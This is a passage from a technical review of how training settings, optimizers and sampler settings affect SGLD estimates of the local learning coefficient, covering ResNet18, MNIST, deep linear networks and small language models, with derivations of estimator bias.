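| Adam | 3.1 | 5.8 | 90.4% |

Adam had both lower estimates and lower accuracy than SGD. Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that the LLC suits SGD better, because Adam rescales the steps and so changes the geometry in which training takes place. Failed runs could explain the lower accuracy more simply. If about 4% of the Adam runs had ended at chance accuracy and the rest had matched SGD, the average would have fallen to 90.4%. But so few failures could not have lowered the average estimate from 12.5 to 3.1.

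A small difference in excess loss could account for that gap. With nβ at 587, an endpoint 0.016 higher above the bottom of its basin has an estimate about 9.4 lower, which is the whole difference between the averages. The standard deviation of Adam's estimates is also almost twice their mean, which implies either a long tail of high estimates or some negative ones. Negative estimates would suggest that some endpoints are not minima. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that Adam reaches more degenerate parameters.

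*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) compared SGD with natural gradient descent (NGD). NGD multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to a change in the weights in each direction. NGD therefore takes shorter steps in sensitive directions and longer steps in insensitive ones. The comparison used fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

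Saghir and colleagues found that NGD ended at higher LLC estimates than SGD across a range of network sizes, with both optimizers at a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128. A higher LLC means less degeneracy. The difference was far larger than chance would produce. They report a significance figure of 1.9⁻³¹, which they call a t-value but which is presumably a p-value.

They also varied how strongly NGD differs from SGD by changing κ, a constant they add to the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues before inverting it, to prevent extremely long steps. As κ grows, NGD approaches SGD with a learning rate of η/κ. Estimates for NGD fell as κ increased, so the gap between the two optimizers' estimates depends on how much NGD reshapes the steps.

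NGD and SGD can take steps of very different lengths at the same nominal learning rate, so matching the rates does not make the comparison fair. In the main experiments, κ was 1% of the average Fisher eigenvalue. Suppose that the eigenvalues of a network with 270,000 parameters add up to 27. Their average is then 10⁻⁴ and κ is 10⁻⁶. For the same gradient, NGD's steps along the flattest directions are therefore a million times as long as SGD's. Saghir and colleagues initially expected higher estimates from NGD because it takes large steps in degenerate regions. After varying the strength of NGD and the learning rate of SGD, they concluded instead that NGD guides training away from degenerate minima, and that longer steps near those minima are not the cause.

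NGD also distributes the optimizer noise differently. Near a good fit, the variance of the gradient across examples in a given direction is close to the Fisher eigenvalue f. Each step of SGD then adds noise of variance η²f/B, most of it in the steep directions. Each step of NGD adds

η²f / (B(f + κ)²)

which is largest where f equals κ, a much flatter direction. If noise in steep directions is what drives SGD away from sharp minima, NGD has less of that protection. Its higher estimates are therefore compatible with the ResNet18 trend, but they show that a single noise scale cannot predict the estimate for every optimizer.

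Saghir and colleagues also measured the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. It was higher for NGD, so NGD's endpoints were sharper overall. Sharpness can raise the estimate even when the LLC is no higher, so neither measure independently confirms the other. However, the trace kept falling after the estimate had levelled off.

Entropy-SGD is designed to seek degenerate parameters, so comparing it with SGD tests whether the estimator responds to degeneracy. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023), the first release of the ResNet18 paper, used both optimizers to train a network on all 60,000 MNIST training images. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 1.9 million parameters. Each optimizer had 80 runs, with different random seeds and the same training data.

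Entropy-SGD had lower estimates throughout training, including at the end. For both optimizers, the estimates were around 1,000, or about 0.05% of the number of parameters. With 80 runs per optimizer, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation is statistically significant at the 5% level. With the five runs per setting used for ResNet18, the gap would have to be about one and a half standard deviations.

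Both optimizers used a learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 512 and a momentum of 0.9, so the formula gives them the same noise scale (20 in the ResNet18 units), but their actual noise differed. Before each update, entropy-SGD takes several noisy steps (five in this experiment) around the current parameters to estimate the local free energy, which it is designed to minimize. Because of these extra steps, entropy-SGD also needs more gradient computations than SGD for the same number of updates.

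Entropy-SGD is designed to minimize the local free energy, which at a fixed training loss means favouring a lower LLC. Like the estimator, it explores nearby weights by Langevin sampling. The experiment therefore shows that the estimate falls when an optimizer targets a low LLC, but not that the minibatch noise of SGD has the same effect.

Other features of this experiment make a simple artifact less likely. Training continued for 200 passes, by which point both optimizers had an error rate below 10⁻⁴ (fewer than six misclassified training images). Their training losses could still differ, but a difference of 0.01 would shift the estimate by only about 55.

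Lau and colleagues also repeated the estimates with localization strengths of 10, 100 and 1,000 and with chains of 100 to 1,000 steps. The estimates rose with chain length, so the reported values near 1,000 are probably too low, but the order of the two optimizers was relatively robust. Their main experiments used the same step size, localization strength and chain length as Hennick and De Baerdemacker, but four chains instead of one. Estimates with these settings can therefore show a difference between optimizers when the difference is consistent and there are many runs.

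### Changing the settings partway through training

Networks trained separately may differ from the beginning. To avoid this, Saghir and colleagues trained one network with SGD until the loss had dropped and the LLC estimate had stabilized. They then made two copies and continued training one with SGD and the other with NGD. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units.

On Fashion-MNIST, with a learning rate of 0.01 for both copies, the estimate rose steadily under NGD and more slowly under SGD. On MNIST, SGD continued at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and NGD at several rates, including 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The estimate stayed roughly constant under SGD. Under NGD, it rose faster and levelled off higher at larger learning rates, the opposite of the ResNet18 trend.

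Any large enough increase in step size might therefore push the network out of its basin and raise the estimate. As a control, they increased the learning rate of the SGD copy from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² and kept NGD at 10⁻⁴. The SGD estimate did not increase, so they conclude that the rise under NGD comes from the direction of its steps. The control does not fully establish this, because raising SGD's learning rate lengthens its steps by the same factor in every direction, while NGD lengthens them most in the flat directions. Larger steps in flat directions alone could still explain the rise.

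The control is more informative about the noise hypothesis than the comparison it was designed to support. It raised SGD's noise scale a hundredfold at a fixed batch size, a larger increase than in any of the ResNet18 sweeps. If the ResNet18 trend held here, the estimate would have fallen. Saghir and colleagues report only that it did not rise, so it may have fallen or stayed the same.

The network had also not finished training at the lower rate, since training and validation loss both dropped sharply after the increase. The drop in training loss would by itself have raised the estimate, so the average loss during SGLD sampling must have fallen at least as much. Further training and stronger noise may have moved the estimate in opposite directions, since the estimates for both optimizers in the entropy-SGD experiment rose during training before levelling off. A cleaner test would start the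 copies from a network whose loss had stopped falling at the lower rate.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker also compared networks that shared a starting point. They took three small language models that others had trained on simple children's stories and continued training them on the same stories with either SGD or Adam. Each run lasted 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16.

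| Model | LLC estimate with SGD | LLC estimate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 77.0 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 40.0 |

The estimates differ by less than 2%, whereas those for SGD and Adam on MNIST differ fourfold. But the training was too short, and the learning rate too low, to move the models far. Adam typically changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, which adds up to at most about 0.01 over the whole run. The close agreement therefore mostly shows that the estimator gives repeatable results near the same parameters.

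### Where the studies agree

Only the ResNet18 sweeps provide evidence on how momentum affects the LLC estimate, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker relate momentum to the spectral dimension instead. Their MNIST experiments provide the only other evidence on batch size, but Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute the correlation to the estimator. For the learning rate, the only support from another network concerns the peak during grokking.

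| Change in training | Study | Effect on the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, SGD | ResNet18 sweeps | Lower |
| Higher learning rate, modular addition | *A Basin-Selection Perspective* | Lower peak during training |
| Higher learning rate, SGD on MNIST | Hennick and De Baerdemacker | Little correlation |
| Learning rate raised 100-fold partway, SGD on MNIST | Saghir and colleagues | No increase |
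| Higher learning rate after a switch to NGD, MNIST | Saghir and colleagues | Higher |
| Smaller batch, SGD | ResNet18 sweeps | Lower |
| Different batch sizes, SGD on MNIST | Hennick and De Baerdemacker | Correlated, attributed to the estimator |
| More momentum, SGD | ResNet18 sweeps | Lower |
| NGD instead of SGD | Saghir and colleagues | Higher |
| Entropy-SGD instead of SGD, MNIST | Lau and colleagues | Lower |
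| Adam instead of SGD, MNIST | Hennick and De Baerdemacker | Lower |
| Adam instead of SGD, brief further training of language models | Hennick and De Baerdemacker | Almost unchanged |

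## How accurate the estimator is, and how far its own settings move the result

The studies of smaller networks differed in their estimator settings as well as their training settings, so some of their disagreement may come from measurement. The main test of the estimator's accuracy is on deep linear networks, where theory gives the LLC and the estimates have been close to it. But changing only the estimator settings has moved the estimate for a single trained network by orders of magnitude.

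### Deep linear networks with known coefficients

A deep linear network is equivalent to a single matrix, the product of its weight matrices. Many different sets of weight matrices have the same product, so the loss is highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024.

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) used the formula to test the estimator on networks with up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues report the same tests and give more detail on the settings. They chose the number of layers, the widths and the weights at random, and gave about half of the matrices a random rank (the number of independent directions in a matrix's output). They fed random inputs through each network and used its outputs as the training labels. Because these labels contained no noise, the network's own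 weights fitted them perfectly, and SGLD could start from a true minimum.

| Approximate parameters | Hidden layers | Layer widths | SGLD step size ε | SGLD steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1×10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
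| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

At every size, the estimates lie close to the theoretical values on plots that span several orders of magnitude. Lau and colleagues also plot the relative errors, but they give no average or maximum. The two largest sizes have fewer networks because computing time was limited and some SGLD chains diverged. The reported accuracy applies only to the chains that did not diverge, and Lau and colleagues do not say how many runs each cause removed.

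They repeated the test from parameters that SGD had found after 50,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, and the estimates were about as accurate. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to checking an estimate at the end of an SGD run, but the noiseless labels make it an easy case. The gradient is zero for every example at a perfect fit, so the optimizer noise shrinks to zero as the network converges, and SGD can settle at the bottom of its basin. The test also used only one learning rate and one momentum. Repeating it with noisy labels and several learning rates would show whether noisier training lowers the estimate, the LLC itself or both.

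Hitchcock and Hoogland identify another weakness in comparing SGLD estimates with Aoyagi's formula. The formula gives the lowest LLC of any perfect fit, but SGLD started from a randomly chosen perfect fit, whose LLC could be higher, so an estimate that matched the formula could be too low. They built a new benchmark from deep linear networks for which theory gives the exact LLC at the starting point, and ran chains of 50,000 steps on 100 networks per size class.

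Plain SGLD was accurate at typical perfect fits, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. At the most degenerate fits, its estimates were consistently too low and more variable. Larger steps didn't help much and caused more runs to fail.

A network with two weights whose product should be zero suggests why. Its loss is w₁²w₂², and its most degenerate fit has both weights at zero. The LLC there is 1/2, but every second derivative is zero, so the loss is nearly flat around that point and SGLD has to move some distance before the loss rises noticeably. With the ResNet18 settings, such a point would add only about 0.002 to the estimate after 3,000 steps.

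If noisy training reaches more degenerate points of this sort, plain SGLD will make the LLC appear to fall more than it does. This error alone would not create a difference between two equally degenerate endpoints.

### Small ReLU networks

The true LLC is unknown for most nonlinear networks, so Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a more exact sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA computes each step from the full data set, then accepts or rejects it with a probability that corrects for the numerical error of a finite step size. They ran both samplers on a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs, for a total of fewer than 900 parameters. The estimates agreed closely for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, although SGLD used only 32 examples per step. SGLD was much faster on the larger data sets.

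Minibatches evidently did little harm here, but the labels were again noiseless, which keeps the gradients of different examples similar near the starting point. In a direction where the gradient had variance 1 across examples, the minibatch noise would have had about six times the variance of the intended noise on the largest data set. The two samplers also shared a starting point and step size, so if the chains were too short to explore the shallow directions, both estimates would be too low by similar amounts and still agree.

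Furman and Lau also tested the estimator on a symmetry of ReLU networks. Dividing the weights and biases that enter a hidden layer by a number α and multiplying the weights that leave it by α doesn't change any output. The LLC also stays the same, but the curvatures rise by a factor of α² for the weights that shrank and fall by the same factor for the weights that grew. The estimate stayed constant to within sampling error as α varied over eight orders of magnitude.

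This result required preconditioning, which gives each layer its own step size. Furman and Lau set these step sizes by hand from the known value of α, because a single step size small enough for the steepest layer would have been impractically small for the rest of the network. The printed factors appear to be inverted. Weights that shrink by a factor of α need steps smaller by α², but the printed rule makes the steps larger by α². This is probably an error in the text, since the printed rule would make the steep layer less stable.

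Localization also works against invariance, because the pull towards the starting point depends on ordinary distance in parameter space, which rescaling changes. The description of the test gives no value for γ, the strength of this pull. The ResNet18 sweeps used SGLD without preconditioning, so this test does not show that their estimates are unaffected by the scale of the weights.

### From linear networks to ResNet18

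Furman and Lau point out that the estimator's accuracy on deep linear networks does not establish its accuracy on nonlinear ones, and that checking it on nonlinear networks would require new theoretical values. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* has since provided such values for its modular-addition networks, but it warns against comparing them exactly with the estimates, because the estimates depend so strongly on the estimator's settings.

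Deep linear networks also have a limited form of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the nearby set of perfect fits. At typical fits, the loss curves upward in each of these directions, so an estimator can pass this test by doing little more than counting steep directions. In other models, the LLC can be lower than half this number, for instance because the loss rises as a fourth power in some directions. Hitchcock and Hoogland caution that results from linear networks may not extend to such cases.

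The tests also compare networks that differ greatly. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's class of roughly 10 million parameters, Aoyagi's formula gives coefficients from about 66,000 to 1.9 million, depending on width, depth and rank. Ranking these networks correctly is easier than ranking several endpoints of one ResNet18, whose LLCs may differ by only a few percent.

Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often each sampler ranked two networks correctly. Two samplers that adapt the step size of each parameter began to rank networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate estimates. Inaccurate estimates can therefore still be useful for comparing networks. But in the larger networks, plain SGLD ranked correctly over a narrower range of step sizes than the adaptive samplers did.

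Some evidence suggests that the method can follow changes within one network. Furman and Lau trained deep linear networks from very small initial weights, which makes them learn in stages, with the rank of the overall matrix rising from one stage to the next. A modified version of the estimate rose as the training loss dropped at each stage. But these are large changes in what the network computes and are just as clear from the training loss, whereas the ResNet18 comparison matters most where the training losses are nearly equal.

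The ResNet18 chains also explored less. SGLD can explore shallower directions when the product of the step size, the number of steps and nβ is larger. This product is about 72 for the 10-million-parameter linear networks in the table and 2.8 for the ResNet18 learning-rate sweep. The linear networks also had inputs as large as 10, which tends to make their losses steeper and so easier to explore. The estimator's accuracy on the linear networks is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy with chains as short as those on ResNet18.

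### Localization strength and inverse temperature

*A Basin-Selection Perspective* repeats the estimate on one trained network with different values of the localization strength γ and the SGLD step size. The estimates vary by orders of magnitude, and at each step size the relation between γ and the estimate is log-linear. The paper attributes this to the volume of parameter space that SGLD can reach, which grows rapidly as the localization weakens.

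Directions with curvature well below the threshold γ/(nβ) contribute little to the estimate. If a network's curvatures are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in γ moves the same number of directions below the threshold, so the estimate falls by the same amount each time, although the LLC has not changed.

A change in γ can even reverse which of two networks has the higher estimate. Suppose network A has 1,000 directions of curvature 1, network B has 2,000 directions of curvature 0.001, and both are flat in all other directions. The table gives the estimates a perfect sampler would return with the ResNet18 value of nβ, about 4,620.

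| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| True LLC | 500 | 1,000 |
| Estimate with γ = 1 | 500 | 822 |
| Estimate with γ = 10 | 499 | 316 |
| Estimate with γ = 100 | 489 | 44 |

Network A is the more degenerate of the two, so it should have the lower estimate. It does with γ = 1, but with γ = 10 its estimate is the higher one. Both values of γ lie within the range that Lau and colleagues suggest for difficult cases. Holding γ constant across networks would not prevent this error, since each row of the table already uses the same γ for both.

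Only the ratio γ/(nβ) matters in this calculation, so dividing nβ by ten has the same effect as multiplying γ by ten. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* recommends raising nβ before using localization, because a larger nβ keeps the samples close to the starting point without adding an artificial pull.

The inverse temperature also causes an error at minima where the volume includes a power of −log δ. If that power is p, the estimate is too low by roughly p/log(nβ), even with perfect sampling. For the loss w₁²w₂² at its most degenerate point, p is 1, and with γ = 1 and nβ = 4,620 the exact average gives an estimate of about 0.41 instead of 0.5. To reduce this error, *A Basin-Selection Perspective* proposes repeating the estimate at several values of nβ, plotting the results against 1/log(nβ) and extending the line to 1/log(nβ) = 0. The correction assumes that SGLD explores the region fully at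 every temperature.

### Step size and failures without warning

A longer chain helps SGLD explore shallow directions, but it does not remove the numerical error of a finite step. For a direction of curvature a, let k = nβa + γ. Each SGLD step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − εk/2 and adds fresh noise of variance ε. The chain settles where these two effects balance, which gives the displacement a variance of

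1 / (k(1 − εk/4))

The correct variance is 1/k, so the samples are too spread out, and running the chain longer does not correct this. The contribution to the estimate is too high by the same factor as the variance, and the chain diverges once εk reaches 4.

With the ResNet18 settings, this error is 0.02% at a curvature of 1, about 2% at 100 and 30% at 1,000, and the chain diverges at about 4,300. If less noisy training ends at sharper parameters, the error could raise the estimates for those runs and produce a trend like the reported one. But the effect would be small unless the network had many extremely steep directions. A hundred directions of curvature 1,000 would contribute 65 instead of 50, while the ResNet18 estimates differ by thousands.

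Making the step small enough to avoid this error can leave the chain too short. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on large networks, the average error of plain SGLD was near zero only at step sizes where a substantial share of the estimates diverged. This may be partly because low estimates from chains that explored too little offset estimates inflated by the large steps. The average also excludes the runs that diverged. Choosing a smaller step to avoid all divergence may therefore produce estimates that are consistently too low.

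RMSProp-SGLD, one of the adaptive samplers, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. It gave accurate values over a wider range of step sizes, but it overestimated the LLC at typical fits, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why.

They also compared the two samplers on individual attention heads of a four-layer language model, where nobody knows the true LLC. RMSProp-SGLD gave similar curves over training at different step sizes, while plain SGLD did not. When the step was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed and returned no number, but plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate estimate. Removing the visibly failed chains, as Lau and colleagues did for ResNet18, would not catch these inaccurate estimates.

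A low acceptance probability is a sign of numerical error, and the remedy is a smaller step. A high probability leaves room for a larger step and a shorter chain. Lau and colleagues' printed instructions, which are to increase the step size when acceptance is too low and decrease it when acceptance is too high, appear to be reversed. However, they used smaller steps for larger networks in their deep linear experiments, which suggests that they followed the correct rule in practice.

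### SGLD batch size and reused data loaders

The SGLD batch size m affects the result through the noise in the minibatch gradients. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* describes sensitivity to batch size as a common weakness of samplers that use minibatches, and proposes a modified sampler to reduce it. In the ResNet18 sweeps, the effect should be small. With m = 2,048, the variance of the minibatch noise is 0.05% of the variance of the noise SGLD adds deliberately in a direction where the gradient variance is 1, and 5% where it is 100.

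Software can introduce a larger effect by tying nβ to the batch size. Timaeus' *DevInterp* (2024) is a software library for estimating LLCs, and its developers call estimation "currently more of an art than a science". Its usage example passes the training data loader, which supplies the minibatches, to both the sampler and the function that computes the default nβ. An older example in Timaeus' *Welcome to devinterp's documentation!* does the same. Neither gives the formula for the default.

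A data loader contains both the data set and the batch size, so the function could use either. If it uses the size of the data set, reusing the loader leaves nβ unchanged. If it uses the batch size, the default is presumably m/ln m, and a sweep of the training batch size would also change nβ. The next table shows how this would change the contribution of a single parabolic direction, with perfect sampling and γ = 1.

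| Batch size | nβ = m/ln m | Contribution at curvature 0.01 | Contribution at curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.8 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 15.4 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 46.2 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 1,024 | 148 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The correct contribution is 1/2 in every case, but a direction of curvature 0.01 would count about eleven times as much at a batch size of 1,024 as at 16. This might explain the batch-size correlation on MNIST, but it is unconfirmed.

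Basing the temperature on a batch size has precedent. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log(100) for a small language model trained in batches of 100. All ten of their runs used this value, so the choice could not distort a comparison between them.

The ResNet18 sweeps also kept m constant, and the size of their estimates suggests that nβ was calculated from the size of the data set. If nβ were instead 2,048/ln 2,048, or about 269, an estimate of 8,000 would mean that SGLD raised the loss by about 30, far above the loss of 2.30 that a network gets by guessing.

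### Fixed settings or settings tuned to each endpoint

*A Basin-Selection Perspective* advises keeping the estimator settings the same when comparing networks, as Lau and colleagues did within each ResNet18 sweep. But using the same sampler step size throughout can inflate the estimate at a sharp endpoint and lower it at a flatter one that the sampler underexplores. If noisier training leads to flatter parameters, both errors push the results towards the reported trend of lower estimates with noisier training.

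Tuning the step size for each endpoint can produce the opposite error. A sharper endpoint needs a smaller step, so a chain of the same length explores less of the region around it and gives a lower estimate. Tuning γ or nβ for each endpoint is even riskier, because these settings determine which directions count toward the estimate. In the example of networks A and B, using γ = 1 for one and γ = 10 for the other would make the comparison meaningless.

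A compromise is to hold γ and nβ fixed, choose ε for each endpoint, and lengthen the chain as ε falls so that the step size times the number of steps stays constant. Every chain then samples from a distribution defined in the same way and has the same opportunity to explore it. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps, so chains with smaller ε take longer to compute.

Repeating the whole comparison at several values of γ and nβ would show whether the order of the networks depends on the threshold. Timaeus' *devinterp package* documents a tool that can do part of this. It repeats an estimate over a grid of step sizes and inverse temperatures, with eight values of each by default. Lau and colleagues report each ResNet18 sweep with only one combination of settings.

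## What the estimator returns at a noisy endpoint

Most of the accuracy tests started SGLD at a perfect fit, where no nearby parameters have a lower loss. SGD at a constant learning rate often stops at a loss above the minimum of its basin, and noisier training tends to stop at a higher loss. The LLC estimate depends on the loss at the starting point and on the length of the SGLD chain. A calculation for a simple loss gives the size of both effects.

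This calculation is original to this reference and assumes that the loss is quadratic around the bottom of the basin and that the localization strength γ is negligible. The assumption about γ holds for the ResNet18 settings, where γ changes a displacement by only about 0.03% over a whole chain. The quadratic assumption is less certain, because SGLD raised the loss of those networks by tenths of a unit or more, and a parabola may describe the loss poorly that far from the bottom.

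### The contribution of one direction

Take a direction with curvature h (written a in the earlier formulas), and let u be the distance from the bottom of the basin. The loss at that distance exceeds the loss at the bottom by hu²/2. If training stops at a distance u₀, the excess loss is ΔL = hu₀²/2. Without γ, each SGLD step replaces u by

(1 − ε·nβ·h/2) u + √ε ξ

The step shrinks the displacement a little and adds noise of variance ε. For small steps, the average of u² after t steps is

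u₀² e^(−x) + (1 − e^(−x)) / (nβh), with x = ε·nβ·h·t

The first term is what remains of the starting displacement, and the second is the spread that the noise has built up. Multiplying by h/2 gives the average excess loss after t steps. Subtracting ΔL and multiplying by nβ then gives the direction's contribution to the LLC estimate:

(1 − e^(−x)) (1/2 − nβΔL)

A long chain that starts at the bottom gives 1/2, the correct value. The first factor is below 1 if the chain is short, and the second is below 1/2 if training stopped above the bottom. The second factor is zero when SGD has raised the loss in this direction as much as SGLD would, and the contribution is negative when SGD has raised it more. The estimate is the sum of these contributions over all directions.

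*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) gives a formula of the same shape for SGD. When SGD starts at an exact minimum and the learning rate is small, the loss in a direction of curvature h rises in proportion to 1 − e^(−2ηht). The formulas are similar because SGLD without γ is SGD with a learning rate of ε·nβ/2 and extra noise. For ResNet18 that learning rate is about 0.00046, so a chain of 3,000 steps has a training time (steps times learning rate) of 1.4. The shortest training time at the end of the learning-rate sweep was 150, so SGLD has about 1% of the time that SGD had to move along shallow directions.

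### How excess loss lowers the estimate

In a long chain, each direction contributes 1/2 to the estimate, less nβ times the excess loss in that direction, so the estimate is too low by nβ times the total excess loss. For ResNet18, where nβ is about 4,621, an excess loss of 0.01 lowers the estimate by about 46, and one of 0.1 lowers it by about 462.

A smaller nβ reduces this bias. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses nβ = 30, at which an excess loss of 0.1 lowers the estimate by only 3. The LLC doesn't depend on nβ, so the bias is also about 154 times smaller relative to the LLC. But the measurement is less local, because SGLD has to raise the loss 154 times as much to give the same estimate.

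The amount of excess loss that SGD leaves follows from a similar argument. Let c be the variance of the gradient across examples in one direction. Each step of SGD replaces u by (1 − ηh)u and adds noise of variance η²c/B. The variance of u settles at the value v for which the shrinkage and the noise balance:

v = (1 − ηh)² v + η²c/B, so v = ηc / (Bh(2 − ηh))

The excess loss is hv/2, which is close to ηc/(4B) when ηh is small. The curvature cancels, because a steeper direction holds SGD closer to the bottom but also raises the loss more for the same displacement. Summing over directions and replacing η by the effective learning rate η/(1−μ) gives

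ΔL ≈ η Tr(C) / (4B(1−μ))

where C is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients (written F in the derivation of the noise scale) and Tr(C) is the sum of their variances in all directions. This is the noise scale times Tr(C)/4. With Tr(C) fixed, raising the learning rate or momentum or shrinking the batch increases the excess loss and lowers the estimate. The bias thus has the same sign as the ResNet18 trend for all three settings, and it needs no difference between the LLCs.

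The next table shows how much the bias would lower the ResNet18 estimates if every run had reached this balance. Each cell gives a range, from the least noisy run to the noisiest.

| Sweep | Reduction if Tr(C) = 1 | Reduction if Tr(C) = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 to 0.45 | 1.1 to 45 |
| Batch size | 0.01 to 0.72 | 1.1 to 72 |
| Momentum | 0.11 to 1.1 | 11 to 113 |
| Learning rate, with μ = 0.9 | 0.11 to 4.5 | 11 to 451 |
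| Batch size, with μ = 0.9 | 0.11 to 7.2 | 11 to 722 |

These reductions are small compared with the variation in the estimates, which is in the thousands. The bias could separate the two ends of the momentum sweep by 1,000 only if Tr(C) were about 1,000. The excess loss of the noisiest runs would then be about 0.22 higher than that of the quietest, which would be easy to see in their training loss.

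The formula leaves out a correction for large learning rates. In the exact result of Liu and colleagues, each direction's excess loss is larger by a factor of

1 / (1 − ηh/(2(1+μ)))

At a curvature of 5 and without momentum, this factor is about 1.01 for η = 0.005 but 2 for η = 0.2. The excess loss in a direction with this curvature would therefore rise about 79-fold across the learning-rate sweep, although the noise scale rises only 40-fold. Shrinking the batch also raises the noise scale, but it doesn't change this factor.

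Liu and colleagues checked the theory on a one-dimensional parabola, using 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps. The exact formula matched the measured variance at every stable learning rate, while the small-step version was acceptable only when ηh was below 1. For linear regression with real minibatches, they approximated the gradient covariance by the Hessian, and the formula slightly overestimated the variance. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the same balance for many directions at once, but only for a linear approximation to the gradient near the minimum. Extending it to the full nonlinear process would require further assumptions.

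### Why the bias fades near zero training loss

Cross-entropy cannot be negative, so the excess loss cannot exceed the training loss. With nβ = 4,621 and a training loss of 0.001, the bias is at most 4.6. Excess loss therefore cannot explain a difference of hundreds in the estimates for the ResNet18 runs that reached almost zero loss.

The noise, and with it Tr(C), also fades as the network comes to fit every example. Suppose that each example's loss is a parabola with its minimum at the same point, and that the curvatures have mean h and variance s² across examples. The gradient noise then vanishes at the minimum. Each SGD step multiplies the average squared displacement by

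(1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B

If this number is below 1, SGD converges to the minimum even at a constant learning rate, leaving no excess loss. If it is above 1, SGD moves away from the minimum. In this setting, the noise affects which minima SGD can stay at, but not how far above the minimum loss it settles.

The distribution that the parameters settle into depends on how the noise varies with position. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) contrasts two earlier approaches. Constant noise and a quadratic loss give a Gaussian distribution, while noise that depends only on the loss gives a probability density that follows a power of the loss.

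*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) assumes a quadratic basin whose minimum has zero loss, and gradient noise whose covariance equals the Hessian. The expected loss divided by the trace of the Hessian is then proportional to η/B. A smaller trace could therefore offset some of the bias. For example, if training with ten times the noise scale ends where the trace is half as large, the excess loss rises fivefold instead of tenfold. But the two assumptions are hard to reconcile, because gradients, and so their covariance, vanish where every example has zero loss, while the Hessian of a quadratic basin does not. The result applies better to runs that still have some training loss.

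The same problem affects comparisons between optimizers, even at equal noise scales. Muon is an optimizer that rescales the update of each weight matrix so that it has similar strength in every direction. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) compares it with momentum SGD, with SGD's learning rate chosen so that both return to a minimum at the same speed. In the paper's local approximation, Muon settles at a higher loss than momentum SGD at every stable learning rate, and lowering the rate does not remove the gap. If momentum SGD had an excess loss of 0.01 and Muon 0.015, their estimates in the same basin would differ by 23.

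### When a short chain makes flatter directions disappear

At the bottom of the basin, where excess loss is zero, the contribution is (1 − e^(−x))/2. Lau and colleagues averaged the loss over the last tenth of each ResNet18 chain, so the typical sample in the learning-rate and momentum sweeps comes after about 2,850 steps. This makes x about 2.6h.

| Curvature h | x | Contribution to the estimate |
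|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

A direction counts almost fully only when its curvature is well above 0.3. Much flatter directions contribute about 1.3h each. The changeover (x = 1) is at a curvature of about 0.4, roughly 1,800 times the threshold that γ = 1 would set in an infinitely long chain. Chain length and step size therefore determine which directions count in the ResNet18 estimates, and raising γ to 10 would have little effect.

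In the flat directions, the estimate is about 1.3 times the sum of the curvatures. That sum measures sharpness, which the LLC is not supposed to measure. If all the directions were this flat, estimates of 8,000 and 2,000 would correspond to curvature sums of about 6,100 and 1,500. The estimate could then fall by a factor of four just because noisier training ended where the curvature was gentler.

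The example below, with three directions, shows how both effects can look like a change in degeneracy. All three endpoints lie in basins that curve upward in every direction, so the LLC is 1.5 in each case. The second basin is a tenth as curved as the first. The third endpoint is in the same basin as the first, but SGD stopped with an excess loss of 0.00005 in each direction.

| Endpoint | Curvatures | Total excess loss | Estimate, ResNet18 chain | Estimate, chain 100 times as long |
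|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of a steep basin | 10, 1, 0.1 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| Bottom of a flatter basin | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.46 |
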